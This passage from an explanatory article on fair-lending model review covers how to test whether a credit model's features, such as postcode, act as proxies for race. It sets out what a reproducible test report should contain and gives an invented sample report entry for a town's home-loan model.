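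These summaries are more useful for reducing gaps than for finding proxies. The general summary, for example, reduced the weight on a feature that is probably sound, the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. A rise of 10 percentage points in that share increased the predicted default rate by 1.4 points instead of 2.6. In the invented town, a targeted summary would include both postcode and utilisation, because both predict race, and it would not show which is the proxy.

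The regulator in this study also knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does, while a real reviewer may have only the lender's charts. Developers can make an explanation misleading, so a reviewer needs to query the model or retrain it independently.

### What a test report should contain

A useful report lets someone else repeat the test and disagree with the conclusion. It starts with a precise question, since a feature can be largely a proxy without being solely one. It describes the data, including where the race data came from and which applicants are missing. It also gives a baseline, such as the result for a random feature or a shuffled protected characteristic.

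The report should also give the detection and false-alarm rates from a planted-flaw check. The people who will read the real results should take part in that check, since readers often miss visible flaws. The reviewer should set the thresholds before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss an awkward result as too small to matter. The report should then give each effect's size and margin of error, and list any untested cases.

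Here is an invented entry for the postcode feature in the town's home-loan model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model use postcode, and does postcode predict default among borrowers of the same race? |
| Data | 20,000 past home loans, half from each side of town, with race as stated by the borrower. Rejected applicants are missing. |
| Baseline | With race shuffled among borrowers, adding it to the regression moved the postcode coefficient by less than 0.05 percentage points in each of 200 repeats. |
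| Planted-flaw check | The test flagged 20 of 20 planted proxies and none of 20 sound features. Each planted proxy matched race for 80% of borrowers. |
| Threshold, fixed in advance | Call postcode a proxy if adding race reduces its coefficient by more than half. |
| Use by the model | Changing the postcode from north to south raises the predicted default rate by 2.4 points. |
| Link with actual default | The coefficient is 2.4 points without race and 0.1 points with it (95% interval: −0.7 to 0.9). |
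| Conclusion | The model uses postcode, and postcode is a proxy for race. |
| Not tested | Weaker proxies, combinations of postcode with other features, proxies for sex or age, and loans made after the sample ended. |

SR 26-2 recommends that banks have their models independently challenged, and an entry like this gives the reviewer something specific to check. The reviewer could ask whether the test would also have caught a proxy that matches race for only 60% of borrowers. If the lender removes postcode and retrains the model, the retrained model needs a new entry.
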